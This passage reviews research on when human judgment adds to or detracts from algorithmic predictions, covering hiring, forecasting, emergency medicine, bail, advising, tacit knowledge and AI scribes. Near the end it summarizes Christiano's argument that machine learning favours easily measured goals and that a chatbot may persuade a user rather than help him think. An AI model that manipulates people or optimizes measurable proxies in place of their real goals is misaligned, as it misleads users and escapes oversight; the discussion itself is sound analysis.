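Meeting someone can make predictions about them less accurate, though people usually feel that the meeting was useful. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students interview other students and then predict their grades for the coming term. The interviewers also knew each student's past grades and course schedule. They predicted more accurately for a student they hadn't met, using only the grades and schedule.

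Some interviewees answered at random. Their interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee picked one by a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. None of the interviewers noticed. On average, these interviewers felt they had got to know the interviewee slightly better than interviewers who received honest answers did. In a second study, people watched a random interview instead of conducting one, and they still made sense of it. In a third, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none.

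Dana and colleagues call one of the causes "dilution", meaning that useless information weakens people's use of good information. This is crowding out in reverse, since the interviewers had the best available predictor as a number but gave it too little weight because they also had a conversation to think about. Tribe expected people to favor the number in such cases, but the interviewers didn't. Both results can be right, because a juror reading a table has nothing as vivid as a live conversation to weigh against it.

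The interviewers were students, and past grades predict future grades unusually well, so the interviews could add little. An employer may also want to know something that grades don't measure, such as whether a candidate can explain an idea clearly. Dana and colleagues' recommendation to stop using interviews for these decisions applies only to unplanned ones. A planned interview, with the same questions for everyone, is closer to Dawes's advice to code first and then add.

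### When managers overrule the software

Students in an experiment have little at stake, but managers who overrule software at work risk their employer's money. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. Half of the new workers who left did so within 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay longer. They adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they liked.

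After the test was introduced, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as a manager hiring a yellow applicant and passing over a green one. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average, but some made many more. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. At locations where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, more than half of the test's benefit disappeared.

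If those managers had known something that the test missed, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than the people they passed over. The researchers could check this using applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% and 12% longer than that red, respectively. The managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output either, because at the firms that measured output per hour, those who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

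Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who were hired after every green applicant had turned the job down. The result still held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires. A more serious limit is that they compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so an individual exception may have been wise even if making many was not. They accept that some managers probably had valuable private information.

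Human judgment has a better record in forecasting. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust the software's figures. The adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average in three of the companies. In the fourth, a retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would cover a busy week, while the researchers scored them on expected sales. They were answering a different question, much like the Allegheny screeners who want to know whether a child is safe now.

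Even in the three successful companies, adjustments reduced error by only 3.6 percentage points, because many poor adjustments offset the good ones. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think a large change takes nerve, since a superior may ask about it later, so planners make one only when they have real information. Downward adjustments also did much better than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, error would have fallen by over 20 points.

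Two field experiments at car-parts retailers measured financial outcomes instead of accuracy, with opposite results. In the earlier one, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Their overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage. A likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for software to use, while a merchant may already have heard from garages that want the part.

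*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the later experiment, in which merchants raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. The merchants adjusted the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to manage the stock. This arrangement resembles the division of labor Dawes recommended, in which people supply information and a formula combines it. This arrangement may explain why the results differ, but the experiments weren't designed to be compared.

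The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues explains how someone with real private information can still make a forecast worse. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η, both measured as amounts above or below. After the adjustment, the variance of the error is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchant's adjustments always add their own variance, var(η). They reduce the total variance only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). A merchant who makes big changes but is right only slightly more often than chance won't reduce it. The merchants in the experiment did. Their adjustments added a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065, so the total fell by about 1,768.

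The top-earning fifth of products accounted for about 97% of that gain in profit, and adjustments to some cheaper lines lost money. The merchants cut the forecast's average squared error by about 60% for growth products but left it almost unchanged for established ones.

### When to trust an intuition

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, wrote a joint article with Gary Klein, who had long studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions saved lives. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person perceives reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had a good chance to learn what the cues predict, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

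A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way meets both conditions, as does an experienced nurse who recognizes an infection in a premature baby before blood tests show it. A stock picker fails the first, because there are no stable cues to learn. The recruiters that Hoffman and colleagues studied probably fail the second, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide. People can feel sure of an intuition whether or not the conditions are met, much as Dana's interviewers felt they had got to know someone who was answering at random.

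Critics of statistical prediction have argued since before Meehl's book that evidence like this doesn't tell a manager what to do about a particular applicant. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to reason that, if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Grove and Meehl replied that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would care whether the gun held one bullet or five, even though a single shot either kills or doesn't.

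That deals with Allport, but not with a person who really does know more. If a merchant has just heard that a garage chain is about to order a thousand brake pads, the fact that other merchants usually get it wrong is no argument against raising the forecast. Averages are relevant only when nobody can tell the good overrides from the bad ones, and the person making the override is badly placed to tell, because false exceptions feel the same as real ones.

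An organization can do better by distinguishing between kinds of override than by allowing all or none of them. In the forecasting and retail results, useful adjustments differ from harmful ones in observable features, such as the direction of the change or how new the product is. A firm with records of these features could let merchants adjust forecasts for new products but not for most old ones, which would crowd out many hunches and lose little information.

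That only works where decision-makers learn the outcomes. A parts retailer finds out within weeks whether the brake pads sold, but a screener who closes a case may hear nothing more about the family unless somebody calls again.

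## The case that people know things the system does not

A formula can be more accurate than an expert who knows something important that the formula leaves out, because the expert may combine the recorded factors so badly that the extra knowledge doesn't make up for it. So although formulas have usually done better on average, this doesn't show that the experts had nothing to add.

Defenders of private information point out that an emergency doctor can ask what medicines a patient takes, and can see that someone who claims to feel fine is pale and sweating. A college adviser may know that a student is failing because he can't afford the textbooks. Defenders think it would be strange if none of this helped predict what happens next, and they worry that an organization that automates the decision will lose information it can't recover from its files. They accept that some of what people notice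 is redundant or mere prejudice, so several have devised ways to test for useful knowledge without first writing it down.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a simple model to show how an expert can lose to an algorithm and still add something. Suppose that an outcome depends on a recorded factor X and on private information V:

Y = X + V + noise

The algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to V. The expert sees both, but registers only whether each is high or low, and is also a little inconsistent. For some ordinary distributions of X and V, the algorithm is much more accurate than the expert. But only the expert's predictions contain information about V, so someone who could extract that information could improve on the algorithm.

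### Patients who look the same

Alur and colleagues tested whether emergency doctors have such knowledge. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates these patients from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. It has no input for blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

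The researchers recorded a bad outcome if a patient needed urgent treatment in the hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. A decision counted as correct if it admitted a patient who had a bad outcome or sent home one who didn't.

| Rule for admitting patients | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those with a bad outcome | Sent home, among those without one |
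|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were cautious and admitted many patients who could have gone home. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would send home 27% of those who had a bad outcome, but a hospital that looked only at the "correct decisions" column might conclude that it should follow that rule and ignore its doctors.

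The test ignores that comparison and looks at patients whose nine facts are the same. Any formula that uses only those facts, however sophisticated, must give two such patients the same score. If the doctors can still tell them apart better than chance, they must be using something else. Let D be the doctor's decision. The hypothesis that the doctors add nothing is that D and Y are independent once X is known, which statisticians write as:

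Y ⊥ D | X

To test this, the researchers first pair up patients who match on X and count the doctors' mistakes. They then toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, they swap the two patients' decisions but leave the outcomes unchanged, so a patient who was sent home counts as admitted and vice versa. They count the mistakes again and repeat this shuffling 1,000 times. If the decisions hold no information beyond X, the real count should be typical of the shuffled counts. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than almost all the shuffled versions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

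If both patients in a pair were admitted, or both had the same outcome, swapping the doctors' decisions doesn't change the number of mistakes. Among 1,000 exactly matched pairs, only 44 could affect the result. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and sent the other home. In the other two, they had done the reverse. If the doctors had no private information, this would be like tossing a fair coin 44 times, and the chance of getting at least 42 heads is less than one in ten billion.

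So the doctors almost certainly knew something that the nine facts left out. The test can't identify what it was. If it was mostly which patients took blood thinners, the hospital could add a tick-box for that, and the doctors would no longer be the only ones with the information. The test also doesn't measure how much the doctors' knowledge is worth. They admitted nearly everyone, so they seldom treated two matching patients differently.

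The test also becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows. When Alur and colleagues used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 were close matches instead of exact ones. With a model like Allegheny's, which uses hundreds of inputs, exact matches would be very rare. A screener might then be responding to a small recorded difference between two families, and the test could falsely indicate private information.

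### Using judgment only where it helps

A year later, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, replaced matched pairs with larger groups. They choose a family of formulas that a hospital could realistically use, then sort patients into groups within which none of those formulas predicts the outcome much better than a guess. Formally, for every formula f in the family and some small number α, each group S must satisfy:

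|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision. Where the decision has no relation to the outcome, the line is flat and the doctor's judgment drops out of the prediction. Where there is a relation, the line has a lower average squared error than any formula in the family, by at least 4 × Cov(Y, D | S)², give or take 2α. (The 4 appears because fitting the line removes an error of Cov²/Var(D), and a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼.)

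For the bleeding patients, the formulas were small decision trees with at most three questions in a row, and the method produced seven groups. The doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within groups. But when the researchers tested the predictions on 724 new patients, adding the doctors' judgment reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

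Doctors' judgment helped most in one of the seven groups. A hospital could consult the doctor only for patients in that group and automate the other 86% of decisions. This would catch 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes, compared with 99.7% when doctors decide every case, but it would needlessly admit 53.6% of the other patients instead of 77.0%. Clinical guidelines call for catching at least 99% of patients with bad outcomes, so a real hospital probably couldn't use this rule. Still, the result shows that doctors' knowledge can add little on average and yet be worth consulting for a group the hospital can identify in advance.

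Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the method to 500 chest X-rays. On 148 of them, eight leading models all diagnosed a collapsed lung. In that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients without a collapsed lung but missed 16% of those with one. The radiologists had only the X-rays, as the models did, so whatever they noticed was in the recorded data, and a better model might learn to find it. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share some of the same habits.

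This weakness also affects the bleeding study's seven groups. A doctor who does better than small decision trees within a group may know something unrecorded, or may be using the nine facts in a way too complicated for a small tree to capture, and only the exact matches rule out the second explanation.

### What the knowledge is worth

Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman put a value on private information by imagining someone who makes the best possible use of everything they are told. Let R(A) be that person's average payoff when they know only the model's prediction, A. Let R(A, D) be their payoff when they also know the expert's decision, D. The expert's contribution is then:

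R(A, D) − R(A)

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate their payoffs with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so taking an umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above one in three.

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30 points. A retired sailor who looks at the sky expects rain on half of such days, and on those days the true chance is 50%. On the other half it is 10%. If he takes the umbrella only when he expects rain, he loses an average of 25 points on those days and 10 on the others, or 17.5 overall. His knowledge therefore saves 12.5 points a day. But if he could only separate days with a 32% chance from days with a 28%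 chance, he should leave the umbrella at home either way, so knowing something the forecaster doesn't would not improve this decision.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore useless information. Real people can't always do that, so the measure is an upper limit. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more restrictive limit, in which the ideal decision-maker must choose either the person's recommendation or the model's and can't combine them.

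People can use far less information than is available to them. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. A model's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available. After people had seen those predictions, their final answers contained only about 30%.

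Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital with five models that read the same chest X-rays. The task was to predict whether blood tests would show a heart problem, so the correct answer didn't depend on another radiologist's opinion. The reports added information to all five models, and vice versa. The radiologists may have known something about the patients' symptoms, or they may have read some of the images better than the models did, but the measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

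The study may also understate what people know, because the researchers reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain" and left out anything that didn't affect that label. Similarly, a doctor who can only admit or discharge a patient may know a great deal that never shows up in the decision.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Private information is harder to detect in a college adviser's decisions than in a doctor's decision to admit a patient. The adviser is supposed to change what happens to the student, whereas admitting a patient doesn't change how badly they were bleeding when they arrived.

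In 2016, Georgia State University joined a randomized trial of intensive advising supported by software that flagged students at risk. It assigned 520 students to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. The students with specially trained advisers had better grades after four years, and more of them had graduated after six. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the advisers had used information that no algorithm had. The advisers had logged their meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as suggesting a schedule change or a visit to the careers office.

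Schechtman and colleagues adapted the swapping test. They paired students with similar backgrounds, such as high school grades and family finances, and tested whether an adviser's action predicted the student's grades that term or whether the student returned the next term. Five of the 20 types of action did. Those five types accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the data, so they estimated that 67% of actions were "potentially" based on information outside the system.

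Three of the five actions predicted worse grades. For example, students whose advisers warned them about their progress tended to do badly that term. The warnings may have done harm, but more likely the advisers had noticed which students were in trouble. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on backgrounds, actions and results can't settle such questions on their own. An action may correlate with an outcome because the adviser chose the right students or because the action affected everyone in the same way.

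They therefore read the advisers' notes. One adviser had found classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another let a student drop a math course and take it in the summer because the student had already managed summer classes. When a different student wanted to put off math just for a break, the adviser pushed for taking it on time. A form could record any one of these facts, but its designer would have to anticipate all of them.

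In the notes, a schedule recommendation also predicted that a student would return the next term, but this was misleading because students who ask about next term's classes are usually already planning to come back.

The 67% figure is probably also too high because the researchers matched students mainly on what the university knew when they enrolled, and left out the grades they earned later. If an adviser responded to last term's failed exam, the test would count that as outside knowledge even though the grade was on record. The researchers also had no access to the software's risk scores. The notes are better evidence than the percentage, although they can't show that a student would have done worse without the adviser's choice.

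### Screeners who saw the wrong score

A technical fault caused the model used by Allegheny County's hotline to calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval.

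This is good evidence that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they had private information, because they could look up many of the records behind the score. A screener who saw a low score beside a long list of earlier referrals could have noticed the mistake without hearing anything unusual on the phone.

The interviews by Kawakami and colleagues suggest that screeners drew on both details from the call and their own beliefs about where the model goes wrong. Schechtman and colleagues cite related research in which hotline workers narrowed racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to the scores. It is hard to establish whether these adjustments kept more children safe, because the county knows much less about the families it decides not to investigate.

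### Outcomes that nobody sees

This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier, in which a decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. Bail is the classic example. A judge can find out whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them.

When outcomes are known only for released defendants, a judge's use of private information can look like error. Suppose that 200 defendants have identical records. The judge notices that 100 of them have relatives in the courtroom who will make sure they come back, and releases only those 100. Ten of them miss their hearing. Of the 100 in jail, 50 would have missed theirs if released. An analyst who sees only the records and the ten missed hearings may assume that the jailed defendants were as reliable as those released, and conclude that the judge jailed 100 low-risk people for no reason.

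Uneven detection of harm can also make error look like private information. Suppose that a screener uses a worthless hunch to pick 100 of 200 similar families for investigation, and that 20 children are in danger in each half. Investigators discover 15 of the 20 in the homes they visit, but the county learns of only five of the 20 in the other homes. The hunch then seems to predict danger, and the swapping test would wrongly suggest that the screener knew something the system did not. The bleeding study had some protection against this because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see when discharged patients were readmitted.

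Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution for bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). They wanted to know whether a model trained on New York City cases would choose better than the judges. Cases reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers started with defendants the most lenient judges released, because they knew how those cases turned out. The model then picked the riskiest of these to jail, until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge would. Its choices prevented more crime than the stricter judges' did.

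"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports simulations of a citywide bail policy in which the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges themselves, as Dawes's models of clinicians had. This suggests that whatever the judges responded to in court that this model did not capture did more harm than good.

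The comparison slightly favors the model. Lenient judges had already jailed the defendants who worried them most, perhaps for reasons that weren't in the file, and the model chose only from the defendants they had released. Some of its success may therefore have depended on information that only the judges had.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

An average can also hide differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Their data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They developed methods for evaluating the overrides even though they could see outcomes only for the people released.

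When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

This result fits the poor average record of overrides in business, and giving all of those judges the same freedom would be hard to defend. But a city that banned overrides would lose the good decisions of the successful tenth. The share of judges with private information could also be higher than 10%, because some of the others may have known useful things about defendants but lost the benefit by also acting on bad hunches.

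### How common it is

Nobody yet knows how often people have useful information that the system lacks. The evidence comes from a few workplaces, which differ in how much a person can learn that isn't on file. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and an adviser may meet the same student for years, but a bail judge often sees a defendant for only a few minutes. The 44 informative pairs of patients are strong evidence about those doctors, but they don't show what a loan officer knows.

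A test may also fail to find private information simply because the sample is too small. When Alur and colleagues ran their test on 100 pairs of patients instead of 1,000, only six pairs could affect the result. The doctors were right in five and wrong in one, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A hospital with only those records might have decided that its doctors added nothing. The problem is worse for broken-leg cases, because a rare fact will appear in very few pairs, even if it is decisive when it does.

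Selective labels make it even harder to tell which individuals have such knowledge. Angelova and colleagues needed new statistical methods and many cases to identify the judges who beat the algorithm. A judge can't do the same from experience, because no one learns how the people in jail would have behaved if released.

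## The case that recording loses or changes what people know

People who hold the fourth view doubt that adding more tick-boxes to a system would capture most of what only the doctors know. They accept that a tick-box works for a fact like whether a patient takes blood thinners, but not for much else. They argue that some knowledge is lost when people write it down, and that an organization may then reshape its work to fit the record.

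### The forest and the inventory

The first chapter of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is about forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield, because timber brought in revenue. In one method, a line of men walked through the woods with nails in five colors, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every tree they passed. Each man started with a known number of nails, so counting the leftovers showed how many trees of each size the forest had.

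The inventory left out most of what local people took from the forest, such as firewood, animal fodder, and bark for medicine. A more detailed inventory might have fixed some of that. But the foresters then changed the forest to suit the inventory. They cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged conifers, mostly Norway spruce.

The first generation of spruce grew very well because, in Scott's account, it was living off soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. The second generation had production losses of 20 to 30%, and the problem took about a century to become clear. Foresters later tried to replace what was missing by putting up nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ant colonies, which schoolchildren often looked after.

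Better records would not have prevented this. While the first spruce were growing, spruce did better on nearly every measurement, so a more detailed inventory would have made the officials more confident. Fungi and insects kept the soil fertile, but the officials didn't know that these mattered, so the inventory had no column for them. The same could happen at a hotline if screeners gradually stopped asking callers about anything the form doesn't cover.

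Scott picked his cases because they failed, and he accepts that other state projects, such as campaigns against epidemics, did lasting good. The forest example is also better evidence that records omit important things than that local people know what is missing. Villagers knew they had lost their firewood, but nothing in the story suggests they foresaw what would happen to the soil.

Scott bases his case for local people on what he calls metis, a Greek word for the practical skill that comes from dealing with a particular, changing place. In one of his examples, Native Americans told European settlers in New England to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac that gives a date will be wrong in a cold valley or a late spring, but the oak leaves respond to the local weather. Yet anyone can write this rule down, as Scott did, and much local knowledge is missing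 from official records only because nobody asked for it.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote about tacit knowledge, which stays unwritten even when someone asks for it. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His main example was that a person can pick out a friend's face from thousands but usually can't say how. The police had begun showing witnesses pictures of noses and mouths to choose from. Polanyi thought this drew out some of the knowledge, but that witnesses could use the pictures only by comparing them with something they still couldn't describe.

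In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, and for a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve that keeps the bicycle up is roughly:

curvature = g × tan(θ) / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by reading it.

Polanyi also thought that a person uses the details of a skill while attending to the whole, so focusing on the details can disrupt the performance. A pianist who starts thinking about each finger may stumble. Polanyi allowed that studying the details can improve the skill later, once the person has combined them into a whole again.

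If he was right, a form will always be incomplete, and filling one in could also make someone's judgment worse, at least for a while. Psychologists have tested the second possibility.

### Describing a robber and tasting jam

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants later spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Of those who had described him, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of those who hadn't. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect "verbal overshadowing".

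In 2014, dozens of laboratories published a joint replication. When participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later, describing him lowered correct choices by only 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes and described him just before seeing the photographs, the drop was 16 points. So the effect is real, but smaller than in the original experiment and heavily dependent on timing. A screener who types notes during a call is closer to the participants who described the robber straight away than to those who waited.

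It's less clear that describing a face damages the memory of it. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky argued in 2004 that describing a face mainly makes people more reluctant to choose anyone. The robber was always among the photographs, so anyone who said he wasn't there was counted as wrong. The difference matters for a hotline because a hesitant screener can ask a colleague for help, which wouldn't restore the memory of a forgotten voice.

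Putting an experience into words may interfere less with memory when people have the right vocabulary. In a 1996 experiment by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, describing a wine made it harder for regular drinkers without training to recognize the wine later, but not for trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. The regular drinkers could taste more than they could describe. Similarly, a screener who has taken calls for years may notice more than she can record with a list of 12 allegation types.

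Timothy Wilson and Schooler studied the effect of writing down reasons instead of descriptions. In 1991 they had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the magazine's expert rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't write reasons. Wilson and Schooler argued that people write the reasons that come easily to mind and are easy to express, such as "chunky", and then change their opinion to match.

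This study is small, and it judged students' ratings of jam by how well they matched a magazine's, which is an odd standard. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues used a better one. Students chose a poster to take home, and when the researchers called a few weeks later, those who had written down their reasons before choosing were less happy with their posters.

If the jam result carries over, some Allegheny supervisors who have to justify an override in writing will give the reason that is easiest to defend and then come to believe it. That reason would crowd out their others without any influence from the score. But supervisors have had far more practice explaining decisions than students have had explaining their taste in jam, so the effect at a hotline could be small or absent.

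### Data that can travel

In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to argue that data are useful because they can travel to people who know nothing about where they came from. Nguyen argues that this requires leaving out whatever those people wouldn't understand, even when it would be easy to put into words. A teacher can write a page of comments on an essay, but only someone who knows the assignment and the student will get much out of it. A grade leaves out that detail and means roughly the same thing to everyone, so a registrar can average it with 30 others and an employer can read the result.

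On this account, adding more fields to a form can't solve the problem, because strangers have to be able to read the new fields too. A county that added "caller's emotional state" would have to define it so that 30 screeners used it the same way, and the definition would leave out whatever depended on knowing the caller or the neighborhood.

Nguyen's argument doesn't show that the lost context would have improved the decision. Past grades predict future grades better than a conversation with the student does, even though they leave out almost everything about the student. Language models have also weakened the argument because they can read the page of comments. But checking a model's predictions about thousands of students still requires a result that means the same thing for all of them, such as a grade or a graduation date.

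His second argument is about what he calls "value capture". People start with values that are rich and hard to define. An institution offers them a simple version, usually a number, and they begin to pursue that instead. One of his examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied rankings of American law schools. Schools differed in what they were good at, so applicants used to have to work out what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once a magazine ranked the schools, many tried to get into the highest-ranked one.

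Tribe feared that jurors would neglect what they couldn't count. Nguyen's law students may go further and stop wanting what isn't counted. Similarly, a screener who starts out wanting children to be safe could end up wanting her decisions to match the score. Asking her what the system leaves out would then help little, because she would judge the omissions by the system's standard.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, reached a related conclusion without assuming that anyone's values change. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. If he wants Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work. If he wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, trial and error won't work, because no quick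 measurement shows whether he has succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Christiano thought that machine learning would widen these gaps, since it can search through far more strategies than people can when the results are measurable.

In the earlier notation, recording more factors adds to X, but Christiano worries about Y. Even if the Allegheny model took in every word of every call, it would still predict placement in foster care, not whether a child is safe. Christiano's argument is about relative progress, though, and the harder goals may also become easier to reach, only more slowly. He also wrote before chatbots were widely used, and Bob can now ask one to help him think through the question. It's hard to tell whether the chatbot is helping him think or just persuading him, which is the problem Christiano described.

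### Who writes the doctor's notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, argues that they lose much of what passes between a doctor and a patient, because meaning depends on tone, gesture and silence as well as words. He expects this to remain true of better scribes, because even a program that registers a pause turns it into data, and in his view the pause only means something to a person paying attention to the patient.

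Brosnahan's paper makes a philosophical argument and presents no new data. Much of it depends on the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's theory that the brain's left hemisphere attends to things by isolating and manipulating them, while the right takes in the whole. That theory is contested, and it makes the argument hard to test. Brosnahan treats all technology as an extension of the left hemisphere, so no improvement to a scribe could count as evidence against his argument.

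The evidence Brosnahan cites on scribes is mostly favorable. In one evaluation, after a year and more than 2.5 million uses, 84% of doctors and 56% of patients reported good experiences, and doctors had saved more than 15,700 hours. Nearly half the patients felt their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen. A doctor who isn't typing can see the patient's face, so a scribe may help her notice gestures it can't record. Brosnahan accepts that this could happen but expects hospitals to fill the time saved with more patients and more paperwork, a prediction that can be tested.

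The loss is more likely to affect the people and decision-support tools that use the notes later, including the same doctor six months on. Doctors' own notes also leave out most of the tone, but a doctor writing them can add "says she feels safe at home, but I'm not convinced". A scribe working from a transcript can't add that unless the doctor says it aloud, perhaps in front of the patient's husband. The doctor also decides what mattered as she writes. Brosnahan cites a 2014 experiment in which students who took notes by hand understood lectures better than those who typed, although a direct replication in 2021 didn't find that advantage.

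### Learning from examples

Machine learning is the best reply to Polanyi. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules, which was slow partly because the specialists couldn't say what their rules were. Machine learning finds a pattern in many examples of what the expert saw, each paired with the right answer or the expert's judgment, so nobody has to state the rules. The economist David Autor, who named the difficulty "Polanyi's paradox", described machine learning in 2014 as one of two ways around it.

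Software can now recognize faces, which was Polanyi's own example. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, even though strong players often can't explain why a move looks right. DeepMind had trained it on about 30 million positions from human games, then had it play against itself. Data can also contain patterns that no expert has noticed. In 2018, Google researchers reported a model that could usually predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors can't do.

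These tasks have clear right answers, though. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested a harder task, judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. Reviewers are bad at explaining these judgments and barely agree with one another. But Gong and colleagues reasoned that a field's journals have been recording thousands of such judgments for decades by accepting some papers and rejecting others.

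Researchers reduced published management papers to short pitches that gave only the research question and the theory. They then trained language models on 4,479 pitches, each labeled with its journal's tier, without giving the models any reasons for the labels. There were four tiers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On 120 new pitches, the best of these models named the correct tier for 59.2%. Leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was correct for 41.6%.

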